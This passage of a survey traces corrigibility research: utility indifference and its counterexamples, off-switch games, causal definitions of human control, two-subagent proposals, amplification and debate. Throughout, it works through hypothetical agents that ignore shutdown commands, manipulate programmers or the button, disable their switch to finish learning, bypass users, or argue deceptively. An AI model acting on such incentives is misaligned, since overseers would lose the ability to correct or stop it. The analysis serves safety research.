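Suppose that the agent is starting a construction project and has to write software for the heavy machinery. It can write careful software that obeys shutdown commands, or careless software that ignores them. The careless version saves a little effort, so it is worth 10.01 under U_N instead of 10. But if somebody presses the button the machines will carry on, which U_S rates at −1,000 instead of 4. After a press the two versions are worth:

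- Careful: 4 + (10 − 4) = 10
- Careless: −1,000 + (10.01 + 1,000) = 10.01

Because the correction fully compensates the agent for the harm its machines would do, the agent chooses the careless version to gain 0.01. Theorem 6 states that the agent prefers any action that is even slightly better under U_N, however bad it is under U_S. For the same reason, an agent rewriting its own code will drop its shutdown mechanism if keeping it is even slightly inconvenient. Arbital's article on utility indifference, a later survey of such proposals, credits the argument to Yudkowsky and Fallenstein. It adds that the minus sign before U_S in the correction should immediately arouse suspicion, citing the general rule "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function."

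A commenter on LessWrong gave an example without subagents. If the programmers press the button with a robotic arm, an agent that makes paperclips might dismantle the arm for its metal. Nobody would then be able to shut the agent down, even though it wasn't trying to avoid shutdown.

Soares and colleagues thought this failure would be hard to fix, because compensating the agent is the central idea of the method. They also saw a conflict between the fourth and fifth desiderata. An agent can't both act exactly like a U_N-maximiser until somebody presses the button and spend effort on staying easy to stop. Telling it to preserve the shutdown mechanism at all costs wouldn't help, since it might use up valuable resources checking the mechanism over and over.

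They added that Armstrong's own version avoided this failure but made agents act as if they held false beliefs, which leads to bad gambles. Suppose the explosives in his detonator example fail 1% of the time, and somebody offers the AI a bet that pays 10 if they fail and loses 100 if they work. The bet loses 98.9 on average, but the AI accepts it because it behaves as if the explosives were certain to fail and so values the bet at +10.

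The second failure of the 2015 formula is that it can give an agent a reason to cause its own shutdown. Suppose that, under U_N, a coin toss is worth 10 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the toss expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so E[U_N | no press] rises to 10. The correction gives the agent that same amount whenever the arm presses the button. The agent now expects 10 whether the coin lands heads or tails, so it builds the arm.

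The critic had put this lottery plan to Armstrong, whose version blocked it by comparing only worlds with the same history up to the random event, by which time the ticket had already lost. The 2015 formula had no separate random event. The plan succeeded against it because the formula compared all the worlds in which somebody presses the button with all those in which nobody does, including worlds where the coin landed differently.

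The agent would also remove an arm that pressed the button after heads. More realistically, if the programmers tended to shut the agent down after events that are good news under U_N, the agent would have a reason to change the programmers. An agent that couldn't reach its button could commit itself to behaving destructively whenever it was disappointed, so that somebody would press the button. These incentives violate the second and third desiderata.

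The coin counterexample is consistent with Theorem 4, which had seemed to rule out manipulation. Under Theorem 4, the agent always prefers the first action with the higher value of E[U_N | no press], and building the arm raises that value. The counterexample refutes only the inference that the desiderata are met because the theorem holds. When Soares and colleagues introduced their formal description of manipulation, they had warned that many manipulative acts would not fit it.

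Soares and colleagues compared the problem with the arm to a fault that the philosopher David Lewis had found in evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it is evidence for rather than by what it causes. Lewis called the result "an irrational policy of managing the news". The arm doesn't make heads more likely, but it makes an unpressed button evidence of heads. Soares and colleagues suggested that some form of counterfactual reasoning might solve this problem, and left the details for later.

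### Penalties and uncertain goals

One of two simpler ideas that Soares and colleagues considered before indifference was to penalise the agent for deception, manipulation, blocking the shutdown button and building other agents without buttons. Suppose the programmers meant to give the agent a goal U* but gave it U by mistake. If they find out, they will replace U, and that outcome scores low under U. The agent therefore has a reason to let them keep believing that U and U* are the same.

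If misleading its programmers is worth 50 to an agent and the penalty for deception is 1,000, a trick that fits the programmers' definition of deception loses the agent 950, but one that falls outside the definition still gains it 50. Raising the penalty to a million doesn't change that gain. Soares and colleagues therefore objected to the agent searching for such tricks at all, and didn't want a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot".

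The other idea was to make the agent uncertain about its goal, so that it would learn the goal from people. In the paper's example, programmers build an agent to maximise the inner satisfaction of all humans and let it learn what satisfies them. They assume that if it does something alarming, they can tell it they are dissatisfied. The agent would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants make people more satisfied, but it would resist attempts to turn it off so that it stopped drugging people. Its uncertainty doesn't help here because it is only about what satisfies people, and the programmers' mistake was to make satisfaction the goal.

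Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that understood that it might be flawed, but they said that nobody was close to formalising that idea. Even U_S, the utility function for shutdown, was hard to specify. If an agent were shut down while constructing a building, stopping all the machinery at once might endanger people nearby, but taking the building apart first could keep parts of the agent running for days. They concluded that the problem was wide open and that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation.

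### Repairs in the comments

When Soares announced the paper on LessWrong in 2014, readers tried to repair the formula in the comments. A commenter called Karl dealt with managing the news. Instead of paying the agent the average of what it would have got in all worlds without a press, Karl's formula paid what it could still have achieved after the observation it had actually made. After a press,

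U = U_S + max U_N − max U_S

where each maximum is over the second actions then available. If the coin lands tails and the arm presses the button, the most that the agent could have achieved under U_N is 0. Building the arm is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching.

Karl's formula still subtracted the value of shutting down, so the agent would still write careless software. A second commenter wanted it to care about shutdown as well. Their first attempt amounted to maximising

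E[U_N | no press] + E[U_S | press]

Karl objected that this would bring back managing the news in both directions. The agent would cause a press after news that was bad for U_N and prevent one after news that was bad for U_S. The second commenter edited the proposal to admit that it failed the second and third desiderata, then offered another:

- If nobody presses the button, U = U_N + max U_S.
- If somebody presses it, U = U_S + max U_N.

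Under this formula the careful software is worth 10 + 4 = 14 and the careless software 10.01 − 1,000 = −989.99, so the agent writes the careful version. It also has no reason to influence the button, because a given observation has the same value whether or not it counts as a press. The commenter later generalised the formula so that the agent would plan as if it had a fixed probability of having to shut down. Karl's proposal was the limiting case as this probability approaches zero.

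Soares replied that MIRI had already found something similar but had not published it. He rewrote the formula with the do-operator, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for reasoning about causes:

- If nobody presses the button, U = U_N + E[U_S | do(press)].
- If somebody presses it, U = U_S + E[U_N | do(no press)].

If the agent has built the arm and learns that the button is unpressed, it can infer that the coin landed heads. The expression do(no press) instead means that something outside the model sets the button to "unpressed", overriding whatever normally controls it, so the agent can't infer anything about the coin. Later causal definitions of corrigibility, and a 2024 proposal to build an agent from two subagents, also rely on such interventions.

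Soares thought the new formula satisfied all the desiderata, but he wasn't confident. MIRI had taken a while to notice the managing-the-news problem in the previous version, and he expected this one to have hidden faults too.

The second commenter suggested that a decision with enormous stakes under U_N could outweigh everything in U_S. For example, an AI might decide that it had to take over the world to save it, build an army of subagents, and conclude that making them obedient wasn't worth the risk of failure. Giving U_S more weight would make it dominate small decisions, so the commenter proposed a U_S that penalised larger failures more heavily. Soares agreed that this would be difficult to specify.

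### The blackmail counterexample

Armstrong then asked what it meant to suppose that an observation was not a button press. To show why the answer mattered, he described a deal based on an idea he credited to Fallenstein. Somebody offers to take 1 unit of U_N from the agent now and give it 2 units later if a certain condition is met. Nothing else affects U_N, the agent's second action makes no difference, and the programmers do press the button.

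In the first wording, the agent receives the 2 units if it doesn't make the observation that a button press produces. When the agent evaluates do(no press), it supposes that this observation no longer counts as a press, but it still makes the observation, so it expects −1 from the deal and refuses. In the second wording, it receives the 2 units if its observation doesn't *count* as a press. The supposition satisfies this condition, so the agent expects −1 + 2 = +1 and accepts. Because the programmers have in fact pressed the button, the agent loses 1 unit and receives nothing in return.

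Soares tried to make the definition precise by splitting the observation into P, which records whether a press has occurred, and R, which is everything else, including the sight of people pressing the button. The do-operator changes only P. If the blackmailer promises to pay unless people press the button, the agent still believes that they have pressed it, expects −1 and refuses. But if the promise depends on P, the agent again expects +1 and pays.

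Soares conceded the point. The obvious fix was to make the agent act as if nobody else could observe P or base a decision on it, but he thought this would be very hard to set up and called it "horribly hacky". Armstrong considered a rule against deals that exist only because of some property of the agent's algorithm, but found it too rigid and wondered whether a probabilistic version might work.

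Soares's definition has another fault, which none of the commenters mentioned. He specified that the agent calculates E[U_N | do(no press)] from what it believed before making its observation. For the coin, this is the average of heads and tails, which is 5. An agent with the arm gets 10 after heads and 5 after tails, for an average of 7.5, while an agent that only watches gets 5. The value of shutdown is the same in every case, so it doesn't affect the comparison, and the agent would still build the arm.

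The second commenter's formula has neither fault. It uses the value of U_N at the observation the agent actually makes, which is 0 after tails and −1 for the blackmailer's deal. Soares introduced both faults when he replaced that value with an expectation about a situation that hadn't occurred. The commenter's formula still has the problem with enormous stakes.

In terms of the responses that Lakatos described, the moves can be classified as follows:

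| Move | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the correction f | Redesign | It changes the agent's goal |
| Penalising deception | Redesign, with the weakness of exception-barring | It depends on a complete list of forbidden acts |
| Karl's formula | Redesign | It changes which worlds the correction compares |
| The second commenter's edit | Surrender | It gives up the claim to meet two desiderata |
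| Soares's do-operator | Redesign | It replaces evidence with intervention |
| Splitting the observation into P and R | Redesign that resembles monster-barring | It redefines "no press", which changes what the agent does |
| Assuming that nobody can observe P | Lemma incorporation if stated as a condition, redesign if built into the agent | Soares suggested only the second |
| Armstrong's rule against certain deals | Redesign, with the weakness of exception-barring | It excludes a class of cases by rule |
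| Soares's concession | Surrender | It gives up the claim for this formula, but not the search for a better one |

In geometry, the picture frame still had a count of 0 after Delta redefined "polyhedron". But when Soares redefined "no press", the agent began to refuse one of the deals, because the definition was part of its goal. The new definition was an improvement, though Soares could check by arithmetic that it didn't go far enough.

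### Later variants

Arbital's article describes further attempts. One was to weight normal operation and shutdown in fixed proportions, for instance

0.75 × E[U_N | no press] + 0.25 × E[U_S | press]

The agent can't gain by changing the chance of a press, because the weights stay the same. But suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth. The agent can commit to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits. The asteroid then misses in every world where the button stays unpressed, and the agent gives those worlds a weight of 75%, so it acts as if it had reduced the chance of an impact from 99% to 25%. Karl had found the same fault in the second commenter's first attempt.

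Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed a way to avoid fixing the weights in advance. The agent would look for an action that was best given some probability of a button press and that would itself produce that probability. With ordinary conditioning, the asteroid can leave the agent without a stable choice, because each plan changes the probability that made it best. Olah and Taylor therefore used the do-operator to cut the connection between the asteroid and the button. Arbital's article raises the suspicion that such an agent would misbehave because it could no longer account for real correlations, and might give the actual world a probability close to zero.

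A commenter on the article questioned the whole approach. Researchers had justified studying corrigibility by saying that an agent should have a kind of intellectual humility, which nobody yet knew how to model. The commenter argued that utility indifference treats only some of the symptoms of lacking that humility. An indifferent agent lets people press the button because it loses no utility when they do. It doesn't consider that they might have noticed a mistake in its goal.

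## Off-switch games and causal definitions, 2016–2024

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, including Dragan and Stuart Russell, modelled a robot that tries to maximise its user's utility but is unsure what the user values. Such a robot would take a press of its shutdown button as evidence that it had made a mistake, which would give it a better reason than indifference to allow the press.

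### Why an unsure robot defers

The robot moves first. It can act, switch itself off, or defer, which means proposing the action and waiting. If it defers, the user either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Suppose the action is worth +10 or −8 to the user at even odds, and only the user knows which. The robot's options are then worth:

- Acting: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−8) = 1
- Switching itself off: 0
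- Deferring: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

Deferring is best because the user blocks the action only when it is harmful. The incentive to defer is

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0}

where U is the action's value and π(U) is the chance that the user allows it. Here Δ = 5 − 1 = 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the user allows exactly the actions that aren't harmful, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action could be either good or bad. The result depends on the link between the user's decision and the action's value. If lightning stopped the robot half the time, waiting would be worth only 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the robot would do better to act.

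The robot can tolerate some human error. If the user makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth 5 − 9e, which is better than acting as long as e is below 44%. But for a robot that assigns 99% probability to the action being worth +10, acting is worth 9.82 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 9.98e, so acting is better once the error rate exceeds about 0.8%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because the right action is clear and the passenger is unreliable.

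For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derived

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π′ is how steeply the chance of approval rises with the action's value, and C is the event that the user overrules the robot's best guess. The robot's uncertainty therefore favours deferring only if the user's choices track the action's value. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the related result that, with a boundedly rational user, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

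Designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because in the Berkeley group's calculations it was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Excess uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

### When the robot's model is wrong

The theorem assumes that the robot has correctly represented what the user might value. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) looked at what happens if a programmer gets this wrong. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the Berkeley group's general framework for robots that learn what people value while helping them.) In his game, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 or −50, with equal probability. There is also a 10% chance that a sign error makes the robot calculate the −50 as +54.

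The faulty robot expects the risky action to be worth either 2 or 54, depending on what it learns about the user, so it prefers that action even when ordered to shut down. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and the action is harmful, which contributes −2.5 to the average. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other 95% of cases add at most 1.9, and the average is negative whatever orders the user gives.

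Carey then tried several repairs:

- Programmers could hard-code obedience to shutdown orders. The user can then order the safe action and stop the robot if it starts the risky one, which is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But a faulty robot that can route around the point at which people could stop it will do so.
- They could offer a large reward for shutting down, but a robot without the fault would then shut down too and do nothing useful.
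- They could use a simple version of utility indifference. This works if avoiding the button costs the robot slightly more than it gains, and fails if the robot can profit a little, for example by reusing the button's hardware.

Another group that included Hadfield-Menell and Russell had suggested that a robot should obey for a while, check whether its model predicted people's orders, and defer permanently if it did not. Carey described a robot whose model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The robot predicts every order correctly, then always carries out the bad action. If the good action is shutting down, the robot passes the check and ignores shutdown orders from then on.

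Carey wanted a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that would work even if the rest of the program contained serious errors. He didn't reject learning from people, and he thought researchers could describe such a module within the CIRL framework.

### When the user knows less

The original game assumes that the user knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) dropped that assumption. Russell was again a co-author, so this criticism came partly from inside the programme.

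In one of their examples, an assistant has code for deleting files from a user's computer. Only the user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

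If the assistant always asks first, the user can't infer from the question which code it has. The user's best policy is then to approve only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Under the best plan, the assistant therefore acts without asking a perfectly rational user half the time.

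If the assistant could tell the user everything it had observed, it could always defer without loss. But Garber and colleagues proved that smaller improvements, such as giving the user more information or letting the two exchange limited messages, sometimes make the assistant defer less under the best plan.

This counterexample shows that a helpful agent doesn't always defer to its user. The agent still benefits the user, who gains 0.75 from being bypassed. This behavior becomes dangerous when combined with Carey's case, because an assistant that is wrong about the payoffs may bypass the person who could have corrected it.

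### When the answer may be misleading

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, used Russell's example of an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel. The assistant thinks the booking is worth anything from −10 to 90 to the user, with every value equally likely. Booking immediately is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so it gains only half a unit. If the user's answer has a probability ε of being misleading, asking is worth

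0.9(1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

Once the error rate ε passes about 1.2%, the assistant does better by booking without asking. Errors might occur because the user is lying or self-deceived, or because the assistant mishears. A more confident assistant would stop asking at an even lower error rate.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had likened deferring to receiving free information, which a theorem says never makes a decision worse on average. Neth points out that deferring also means giving up the option to ignore the answer. At ε = 2%, an assistant that could hear the answer and then decide would still expect 40, because it would book regardless of what the user said, while one that handed over the decision would expect slightly less.

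The theorem about information also has conditions. An agent that gives extra weight to worst cases may avoid evidence because the evidence could mislead it. An agent that isn't certain it will update its probabilities correctly may do the same, and exact updating is computationally intractable in general.

One reply is that an agent shouldn't always defer to somebody who makes mistakes. Neth accepts that refusing to defer can be rational, but only if the agent's starting probabilities are reasonable. The off-switch game was supposed to protect people from badly specified goals, and specifying those probabilities may be as hard as specifying the goals. Another reply is that failures would be rare. Neth answers that a single failure could be irreversible and that people often misreport their preferences.

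### When the robot has learned enough

A robot that defers because it is unsure may stop deferring once it is sure. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* adds that it may resist shutdown earlier, so that it can finish learning. In the example of +10 or −8, suppose the robot can disable its switch, watch the user until it knows the action's value, and then act only if the action is good. This plan is worth 5, the same as deferring to a perfect user. If the user errs 10% of the time, deferring is worth only 4.1, so the robot prefers to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged this limit, noting that in their model the user's decision was the robot's only source of information.

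This would do no harm if the robot ended up with the right goal. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI with the wrong one. It plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It is unsure about the colour, so it has a reason to consult people, but nothing they tell it will make it reconsider the paperclips.

Arbital explains why designers can't keep an AI deferring to people by making it believe that it can't learn its true goal from watching them. The AI has a reason to defer only if people's behaviour reflects the right goal, and in that case it can learn the goal from their behaviour. If no observation could show which goal was right, the AI would average over the possibilities and act as if it had a fixed goal.

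One defender of the approach answered this objection in the comments on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, a 2024 LessWrong post by John Wentworth and David Lorell. The commenter argued that a sound reasoner never becomes completely certain and should always allow for a malfunction it can't detect. In the commenter's view, an AI that really understood human values better than people do should demand good evidence before shutting down, since a drunk or a small child shouldn't be able to stop it. It would also obey an informed collective decision to shut it down, because people value keeping control.

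Another participant replied that some remaining doubt is enough only if the information people could still provide is worth more to the AI than the resources they use up. The participant thought the point about valuing control was good, but drew a different lesson from it. If corrigibility is part of human values, a type of agent that can't represent corrigibility will have trouble representing human values too.

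The disagreement is about whether designers can give an AI starting beliefs that lead it to the right goal. If they can, it matters little that the AI's deference fades, but otherwise the AI stops deferring when people most need to correct it.

### Interruptions and balancing terms

In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong continued the work on indifference by studying safe interruptibility, which concerns what a learning agent infers from being stopped. Suppose a robot's outdoor job is worth 10 and its indoor job 6, but half the time people stop it partway through the outdoor job and it earns nothing. If the robot averages the rewards it receives, it values the outdoor job at 5 and learns to stay indoors, so people have accidentally changed its behaviour by using the switch.

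Some learning methods avoid this. Q-learning, a standard one, adjusts its estimate of an action's value towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward, γ discounts later rewards, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. The estimate assumes that the robot will take the best next action, even if somebody then forces it to take another. The outdoor job therefore keeps its value of 10. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the result, such methods still learn the best policy for the given reward, provided that there are limits on how often people interrupt. It doesn't show that an agent that understood its switch would leave it alone.

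In 2019 Koen Holtman extended indifference to agents that act over many steps. One balancing term compensates the agent for a button press, so that it pursues its normal goal before the press and the shutdown goal afterwards. A second term is meant to keep it from building successors that ignore the button. Holtman tested his agents in a simulated world where a press should make them switch from building petrol cars to electric ones.

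Commenters on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* disagreed about whether Holtman's design works. One co-author, who hadn't seen Holtman's paper before, spent about an hour on it and concluded that Holtman's agents would still build successors that resisted shutdown. A defender replied that the first term alone leaves the agent indifferent between the two types of successor, that the second term restores the right preference, and that the simulation shows this.

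The first term's effect depends on what the agent assumes while it plans. If it plans as if nobody will press the button, it rates a successor that would stop as highly as one that wouldn't. If it expects a press but ignores the change of goal, it rates the obedient successor lower. The defender offered to run any counterexample in the simulator. The author proposed a choice between a machine that makes petrol cars forever and one that changes over after a press, but was less confident of the result for an agent with both terms. The thread doesn't report a result.

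### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, took a different approach. Before proposing another formula, they defined what it should achieve. Their model is a causal diagram in which the agent acts, a person may ask it to shut down (H = 0), the agent acts again, and the agent and any subagents either stop (S = 0) or continue. They split control over shutdown into three properties:

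- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If an intervention makes the person ask for shutdown, everything stops.
- **Vigilance:** the person asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, continuing is worse on average than stopping.
- **Caution:** stopping the agent leaves people no worse off, on average, than a neutral baseline of 0.

Vigilance, obedience and caution together guarantee that the agent does no harm on average. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant person asks for shutdown and an obedient agent complies, so people do at least as well as if the agent had always stopped. Caution ensures that their average utility in that case is at least 0. Without caution, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

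The definitions also distinguish an agent that people control from one that happens to do what they want. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction, works out what the user really wanted, and does the opposite of what it was told. It shuts down at the right times, but if the user came to care only about being obeyed, it would be worse than having no chatbot.

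They then compared earlier methods. Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, avoids utility indifference's problem with disobedient subagents by maximising

E[R_N | do(no request)] + E[R_S | do(request)]

where R_N rewards the normal task and R_S rewards shutting down. An agent that maximises this sum writes the careful software in the construction example. But removing the incentive to influence a shutdown request doesn't keep the person vigilant. In a counterexample, an agent manipulates its operator because doing so increases its normal reward. The operator then sometimes fails to ask for a shutdown that is needed, and the average result is −0.25, compared with 0 for shutting down.

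Carey and Everitt also constructed a counterexample to CIRL, in which the agent does slightly better by distorting the operator's reports and then decoding them than by leaving the operator alone. If the agent is wrong about how the distortion works, the expected result is −2/3, whereas obeying would have yielded 2/3.

Carey and Everitt's algorithm maximises any chosen reward subject to all three properties. In Lakatos's terms, this is lemma incorporation. The algorithm guarantees the result, but two of the properties refer to the person's true utility function. Carey and Everitt acknowledged that anyone who could write that function down could build an agent to maximise it. They expected designers to approximate the properties, for instance by having AI advisers debate a plan or by favouring actions with small, reversible effects.

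### Two subagents that must agree

Wentworth and Lorell returned to the 2015 version of the shutdown problem and proposed an agent made of two subagents, each with a veto. If the subagents disagree, the agent takes a default action. The first subagent maximises normal utility as if an intervention from outside the world will leave the button unpressed, and the second maximises shutdown utility as if such an intervention will press it.

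In Wentworth and Lorell's proposal, one subagent is sure that the shutdown button won't be pressed and a second is sure that it will, so they agree that whichever is right will control the agent afterwards. The second should veto careless software for construction machines, because it expects a shutdown and the machines would keep running. Neither subagent sees any way to influence the button. Wentworth and Lorell were least confident about this claim, since outsiders might offer the agent bets that gave it a reason to interfere. They also noted that the second subagent would veto everything if it liked the default action best.

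Readers soon suggested counterexamples. The agent treats a press as independent of the person pressing the button, so somebody who knows the two are connected could win bets against it. One proposed fix was to add a third subagent that bets using realistic probabilities, but its proposer couldn't say whether this would bring back an incentive to influence the button. Another reader pointed out that Soares and colleagues had made much the same objection about bad bets to Armstrong's 2010 scheme.

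Another objection was that the second subagent would veto worthwhile investments. For example, if an action loses 1 now and gains 10 at every later step, the subagent would count only the loss because it expects a shutdown before the first gain. The reply was that this subagent has a different utility function, which need not count that loss. This resolves the example but leaves more work for whoever writes the shutdown utility function.

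One reader of Wentworth and Lorell's proposal described a lottery in which both subagents seemed to gain by agreeing to manipulate the button if the AI won. The reader had calculated this with ordinary conditional probabilities, as in the earlier problem of managing the news. When a reply explained that the proposal used interventions instead, the reader withdrew the case and offered a better one. Both subagents want an accurate reading of the button, but neither cares whether people can reach it, so they might lock it in a vault full of sensors. Wentworth and Lorell had already conceded that their agent wouldn't actively protect the button or its operators, and the vault case shows how this could make the button useless.

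### Finding the same idea again

Everitt commented that Wentworth and Lorell's proposal seemed closely related to Taylor's causal indifference, and mentioned his own paper with Carey. Both schemes evaluate normal operation and shutdown under separate interventions. Taylor added the two values, whereas Wentworth and Lorell gave each value to a subagent and let the two subagents bargain. Another commenter found Soares's 2014 do-operator formula and observed that the earlier versions had no subagents. The notice promoting the post on LessWrong had nevertheless included the comment that "bringing in causal counterfactuals seems like a neat trick".

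Wentworth and Lorell had read the 2015 paper and borrowed its assumptions. That paper contained the version that failed and only suggested that counterfactual reasoning might help. The formula for the attempted repair was in the comments on a LessWrong announcement, so someone who read only the paper would miss it.

Publishing more papers wouldn't be enough. Carey and Everitt had reviewed causal indifference the year before, and Holtman's paper was already five years old. The author who had read Holtman's paper complained that its notation hid the main ideas, and the defender called starting again "wasteful at best, and hubristic at worst".

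The repetition did only modest harm in this case, because the comments supplied the history and the bargaining subagents were a new idea. A single thread also can't show how often researchers repeat old work. But readers had to rediscover the objection about bets, which the authors could have checked before posting if there had been a shared list of counterexamples. The appendix to Carey and Everitt's paper is a small list of this kind, with cases stated precisely enough for anyone to test a new formula on them.

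## Amplification, debate and obfuscated arguments, 2016–2020

Even Carey and Everitt's vigilant person may know too little to notice that a shutdown is needed. While other researchers worked on off switches, Paul Christiano and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI looked for ways to let people judge work they couldn't do themselves. They proposed two schemes, iterated amplification and debate, which both break a hard question into pieces small enough for a person to handle.

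### Iterated amplification

Christiano had described versions of amplification on his blog by 2016. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, gave the example of comparing two designs for a city's transit system. Snap judgments would be unreliable, and waiting to see how each design worked out would take ten years. But a person could ask helpers which design is more useful, which costs more and what might go wrong with each, and then weigh the answers. The helpers are copies of the model in training:

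1. A person receives a question and breaks it into subquestions.
2. Copies of the current model answer the subquestions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The model learns to give that answer directly, without the intermediate steps.

At first the model answers at random, so it learns only what the person can work out alone. Its simple answers then help the person with slightly harder questions, and the model learns from the person's answers to those. If all goes well, it eventually approximates an enormous team of people working together.

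Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five toy tasks, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the person. In one task, each of 64 items has an arrow to an item in the same set, and a question might be which item you reach after following 40 arrows. The algorithm queries the model twice, first for where 20 arrows lead and then for where 20 more lead from there. A model that can follow 20 arrows can therefore help produce training answers for 40. The models learned all five tasks almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers.

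These tasks were easy to split up, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the results did not show whether people could split up real questions. The method assumes that a person coordinating several copies of the model can do better than one copy alone. The researchers thought this likely, because even a 10% improvement would give the model something to learn from.

### A language that no supervisor knows

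Critics had already suggested a case in which the assumption seems to fail. Suppose a model has to translate from a language that none of its supervisors know. It might learn the language by finding patterns in a huge collection of texts. But a supervisor can't break "What does this sentence mean?" into easier questions, because the evidence for the answer is spread across the whole collection. Critics raised a similar difficulty about flashes of insight.

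Christiano recalled first discussing the translation case at a workshop in about 2016. At the time, he thought that amplification might be able to do the learning as well. For instance, some helpers could study half of the texts while others studied the rest, and a person could combine their findings. He later realised that the findings from each half would be too large for the model to memorise and would take too much computation to reproduce for each question.

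Eliezer Yudkowsky made a broader objection in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. When he raised a difficulty, Christiano's reply would partly answer it but seemed to make other difficulties worse. Yudkowsky couldn't see a version of the scheme that avoided them all. This is a risk with any proposal that is still vague, because its author can answer each counterexample with a different version.

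In 2021 a reader asked Christiano what had changed his mind, given that people had known about the translation case for years. He replied that until mid-2017 he had thought something like amplification might work without many big changes. By early 2018, months before the paper appeared that October, he believed that the approach needed fundamentally new ingredients.

Christiano didn't attribute the change to one decisive counterexample. He had almost always been able to think of some way amplification might fail. But he had spent much of his time since 2016 on applied work and hadn't been clear about what a scheme must do to be safe in the worst case, the standard on which he later built a general research method. His colleague Geoffrey Irving was never as worried, partly because he wanted a method that was good enough in practice. Even in 2021, Christiano didn't think it was obvious that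 amplification couldn't work, and he said nobody had written up very clean arguments against it.

### How debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei wrote in *AI safety via debate* (2018) that they came across debate while trying to understand amplification better. Amplification relies on a person to think of useful subquestions, whereas debate gives this job to an opponent.

In a debate, two AI systems state their answers and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks whichever said the most useful true things. If the question is where to go on holiday, one debater might say Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge hears only the line of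 argument that the debaters thought most likely to settle the question, not every argument about beaches and weather. The scheme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

Irving and colleagues illustrated this with counting prime numbers. In a small version, a debater claims there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The debater must split the nine between the two halves of the range, and claims five up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. The opponent knows the four is correct and challenges the five. The debater then claims three primes up to 5 and two from 6 to 10, and the opponent challenges the two. After two more splits, the debater is left defending the claim that 9 is prime. The judge only has to check some addition and notice that 9 is 3 × 3. Since each round halves the range, a debate about the first million numbers would take about 20 rounds.

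A theorem in the paper generalises this example. A judge who can only check a proposed solution can decide problems in the class NP, where each correct "yes" has a proof that is quick to check. A completed sudoku is a familiar example. If two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can decide any problem in PSPACE. This much larger class contains everything that a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. An answer wins if

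∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

Here q is the question, the x's are the debaters' statements and H is the judge. The formula means that there is an opening statement such that, for every reply, there is a further statement, and so on, until the judge accepts the answer.

The theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the example, the opponent needs to know the correct number of primes in each half to decide which claim to challenge. Irving and colleagues described their results as analogies and didn't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

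Irving and colleagues also found a counterexample of their own. Two debaters can argue about the outcome of a long simulation by repeatedly halving it, much as they do with the primes. But if each step involves chance, a dishonest debater can choose random results that are individually plausible but together produce an extremely unlikely outcome. No single step is wrong, so the opponent has nothing to challenge. They left this problem open.

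"AI safety via debate" (2018) reported an experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs could see the whole picture and argued for different digits by revealing pixels to a third program, the judge. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels chosen by the debaters. The debater arguing for the wrong digit had to name that digit in advance, and without this rule accuracy was only 74.4%. The debaters couldn't lie about a pixel, however, so the experiment didn't test how well debate would work with evasive or misleading language.

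### Debates between people

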